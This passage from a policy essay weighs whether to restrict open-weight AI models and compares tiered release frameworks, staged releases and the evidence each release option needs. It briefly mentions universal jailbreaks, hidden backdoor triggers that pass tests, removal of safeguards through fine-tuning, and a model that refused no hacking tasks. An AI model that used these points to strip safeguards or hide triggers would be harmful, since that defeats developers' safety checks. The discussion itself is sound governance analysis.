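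Some misuse of open-weight models is visible because people share the output, as with synthetic child abuse images. For hacking, Tse and colleagues suggest that developers study abuse of comparable hosted models to infer what people do with downloaded ones. This would miss anything criminals do only in private, but it would draw on the better records available for hosted models.

### The case against limits on open weights

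Gomes argues that restricting open models moves the risk somewhere harder to see. If people can't get a capable model legally, some will turn to foreign providers, informal copies or smuggled chips, and nobody will monitor their use. The main evidence is chip smuggling despite US export controls. By December 2025 the Justice Department had broken up a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips in eight months. In a survey of 302 security leaders, 69% said their organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools.

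These figures show that people evade restrictions, but not that restrictions increase harm. Most employees who use a banned chatbot are presumably trying to finish their work, and a restriction that 10% of people evade may still stop the other 90%. The argument is much stronger when only one country imposes the restrictions. Chinese companies publish most of the leading open-weight models, so an American ban on publishing weights would leave Kimi and GLM available while removing American alternatives.

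Gomes also stresses that restricting open models would hurt countries without their own AI infrastructure. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and 30 of those offer the chips that AI needs. Governments elsewhere can still download a small model and adapt it to their own languages and laws. Without open weights, they would have to send their data to foreign companies. Instead of restricting models, Gomes would build controls into the chips, which could log training runs and limit unapproved ones. Tse and colleagues note that similar hardware controls haven't been demonstrated for the largest models, and they wouldn't affect the many chips already in use.

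Brooks (2025), in *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, makes a broader case for openness by default. Brooks, who previously led public policy at Stability AI, concedes that open models are easier to misuse than equivalent closed ones and may be impossible to withdraw, but argues that crimes can also be stopped outside the model. For example, banks can block payments, fertiliser sellers can control what they sell, and security companies can fix flaws. Brooks concludes that governments should restrict a model only if they have confident evidence of a serious risk that they can't reduce more cheaply.

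Brooks thinks the alternative is an economy where everybody rents essential tools from a few companies. Developers had already published more than 160,000 adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen models and 140,000 of Meta's Llama, many for uses that Alibaba and Meta would never have served.

Brooks wrote in August 2025 that the best models gave criminals "only negligible advantages". That claim is now harder to defend for hacking, given what Mythos can do and what the NCSC reported in November 2026, but the rest of the argument doesn't depend on it. If cheap models mainly help attackers exploit old flaws, as the NCSC found, then repairing those flaws protects people whether attackers use open or closed models.

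### The case for caution

Brooks would wait for confident evidence of harm, but by the time it arrives, a model's weights may be on thousands of computers. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, warn that the absence of a catastrophe so far isn't evidence of safety. Models' abilities are growing quickly, and without systematic testing, people may learn that a model was too dangerous only after someone has misused it.

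A rough calculation shows when waiting is worthwhile. Suppose that publishing a model would cause harm *h* per month and bring benefits *b* per month, and that the developer delays for *D* months. If a rival will publish an equally capable model after *r* months, the delay is worth

(*h* − *b*) × min(*D*, *r*)

Suppose releasing a model would cause $10 million of harm and provide $4 million of benefits each month. Delaying the release by six months prevents a net loss of $36 million if nobody else publishes, or $12 million if a rival does so after two months. A rival's release ends the protection from the delay, which partly supports the common argument that caution is pointless because somebody else will publish anyway. But it also ends most of the loss of benefits, because users can then get them from the rival's model.

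The sign of the result depends on whether *h* is larger than *b*, and people usually disagree about that. Delaying also lets the developer learn more and publish the model if it proves harmless.

People can favour caution about release without trusting closed companies. Özcan and colleagues criticise how unevenly developers decide what is safe. Anthropic judged in 2025 that Claude Opus 4 might help people to make weapons and added safeguards, while DeepSeek published an updated R1 that scored higher on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks don't measure skill with weapons, as Özcan and colleagues acknowledge, so the comparison doesn't prove that R1 was dangerous. But it shows that one company can publish a model similar to one that another company thinks it must guard, and there is no common test for deciding which company is right.

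### Tiered release decisions

Several proposals replace the choice between open and closed with a series of options, each requiring stronger evidence than the one before. Özcan and colleagues would allow a model to be more open the safer it is shown to be. Anyone could still download most models. If a model crosses a safety threshold but is still valuable to science, only credentialed researchers could download its weights, much as the UK Biobank screens the scientists who use its medical data. Others could work with the model in a "sandbox", a controlled environment that doesn't give them the weights. Government safety institutes would help set the thresholds. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any level of openness.

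Tse and colleagues sort releases into three zones. In the green zone, the risk is acceptable even after somebody has removed the model's safeguards, and the developer can publish the weights. In the yellow zone, the developer limits or stages the release. In the red zone, the developer suspends the release until a new evaluation gives a better result. Their test considers the model's abilities, where people will use it, who might attack with it and how well society can cope. The same model might therefore move from yellow to green as defences improve.

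Z.AI, which co-wrote that framework, had already tried a staged release. In August 2026 it said it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks of testing and stronger safeguards because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Vetted security partners used the model first, then API customers, then everyone else.

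This was an improvement on the company's previous release, but two weeks is very little time for hospitals and small companies to prepare. The safety nonprofit SaferAI gave GLM-5.2 hacking and dual-use biology tasks, and the model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. CAISI, the US government's testing body, judged GLM-5.2 the best open-weight model for hacking at its release but well behind the strongest closed American models. Such comparisons help place a model in a tier if they also cover the model with its safeguards removed.

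The proposals and the test results suggest different evidence for each way of releasing a model.

| Release option | Evidence that would support it | How the evidence could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted, vetted users only | Checks on who the users are, and monitoring that catches stolen accounts | A trusted employee may misuse the access |
| Hosted, open to the public | The time and money skilled testers need for a universal jailbreak, how soon the provider notices and repairs one, and protection against theft of the weights | The next version's safeguards may be weaker |
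| Hosted, with fine-tuning | The same tests on versions that customers have altered | A hidden trigger may pass the tests |
| Gated download | Worst-case tests showing that a leak would be tolerable | Better attack methods may appear before the leak does |
| Open weights | Worst-case fine-tuning with web search and other tools, a comparison with what attackers can already get, and signs that defenders are ready | Attack methods improve, but nobody can recall the weights |

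The last two rows require almost the same evidence, since a developer that can't rule out a leak should assume that one will happen. For open weights, the developer also needs a safety margin for future methods. For example, a developer willing to host models that score up to 60 on a test of dangerous skill might publish the weights only of models that score up to 50, because fine-tuning could raise the score. No study yet shows how wide that margin should be. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that the gap in dangerous ability between a model with safeguards and the same model without them grows with model size, so a margin that suits a small model may be too narrow for a large one.

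The two sides agree more than the public debate suggests. Brooks would accept a rule that developers of the most capable models obtain an outside evaluation before release, share the findings with a government institute and document their reasons for publishing, which is close to what Özcan and colleagues want. They disagree about what should happen when the evaluation is inconclusive, as it often will be. Brooks would let the developer publish, while Özcan and colleagues would first want credible evidence that the risks are manageable.

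Kimi K3.1 Pro is such a case. Moonshot AI published tests of its hacking skill, but none of how easily someone could restore what the company had removed. Under Brooks's rule, an outside evaluator would have examined the model before 4 November, and Moonshot AI could still have released it with a written explanation. Under the stricter rule, Moonshot AI would have offered the model only through its own service, or to approved researchers, until it had the missing result. Tse and colleagues' yellow zone would probably have led to a similar restriction, because their framework calls for worst-case fine-tuning tests before a developer publishes weights.
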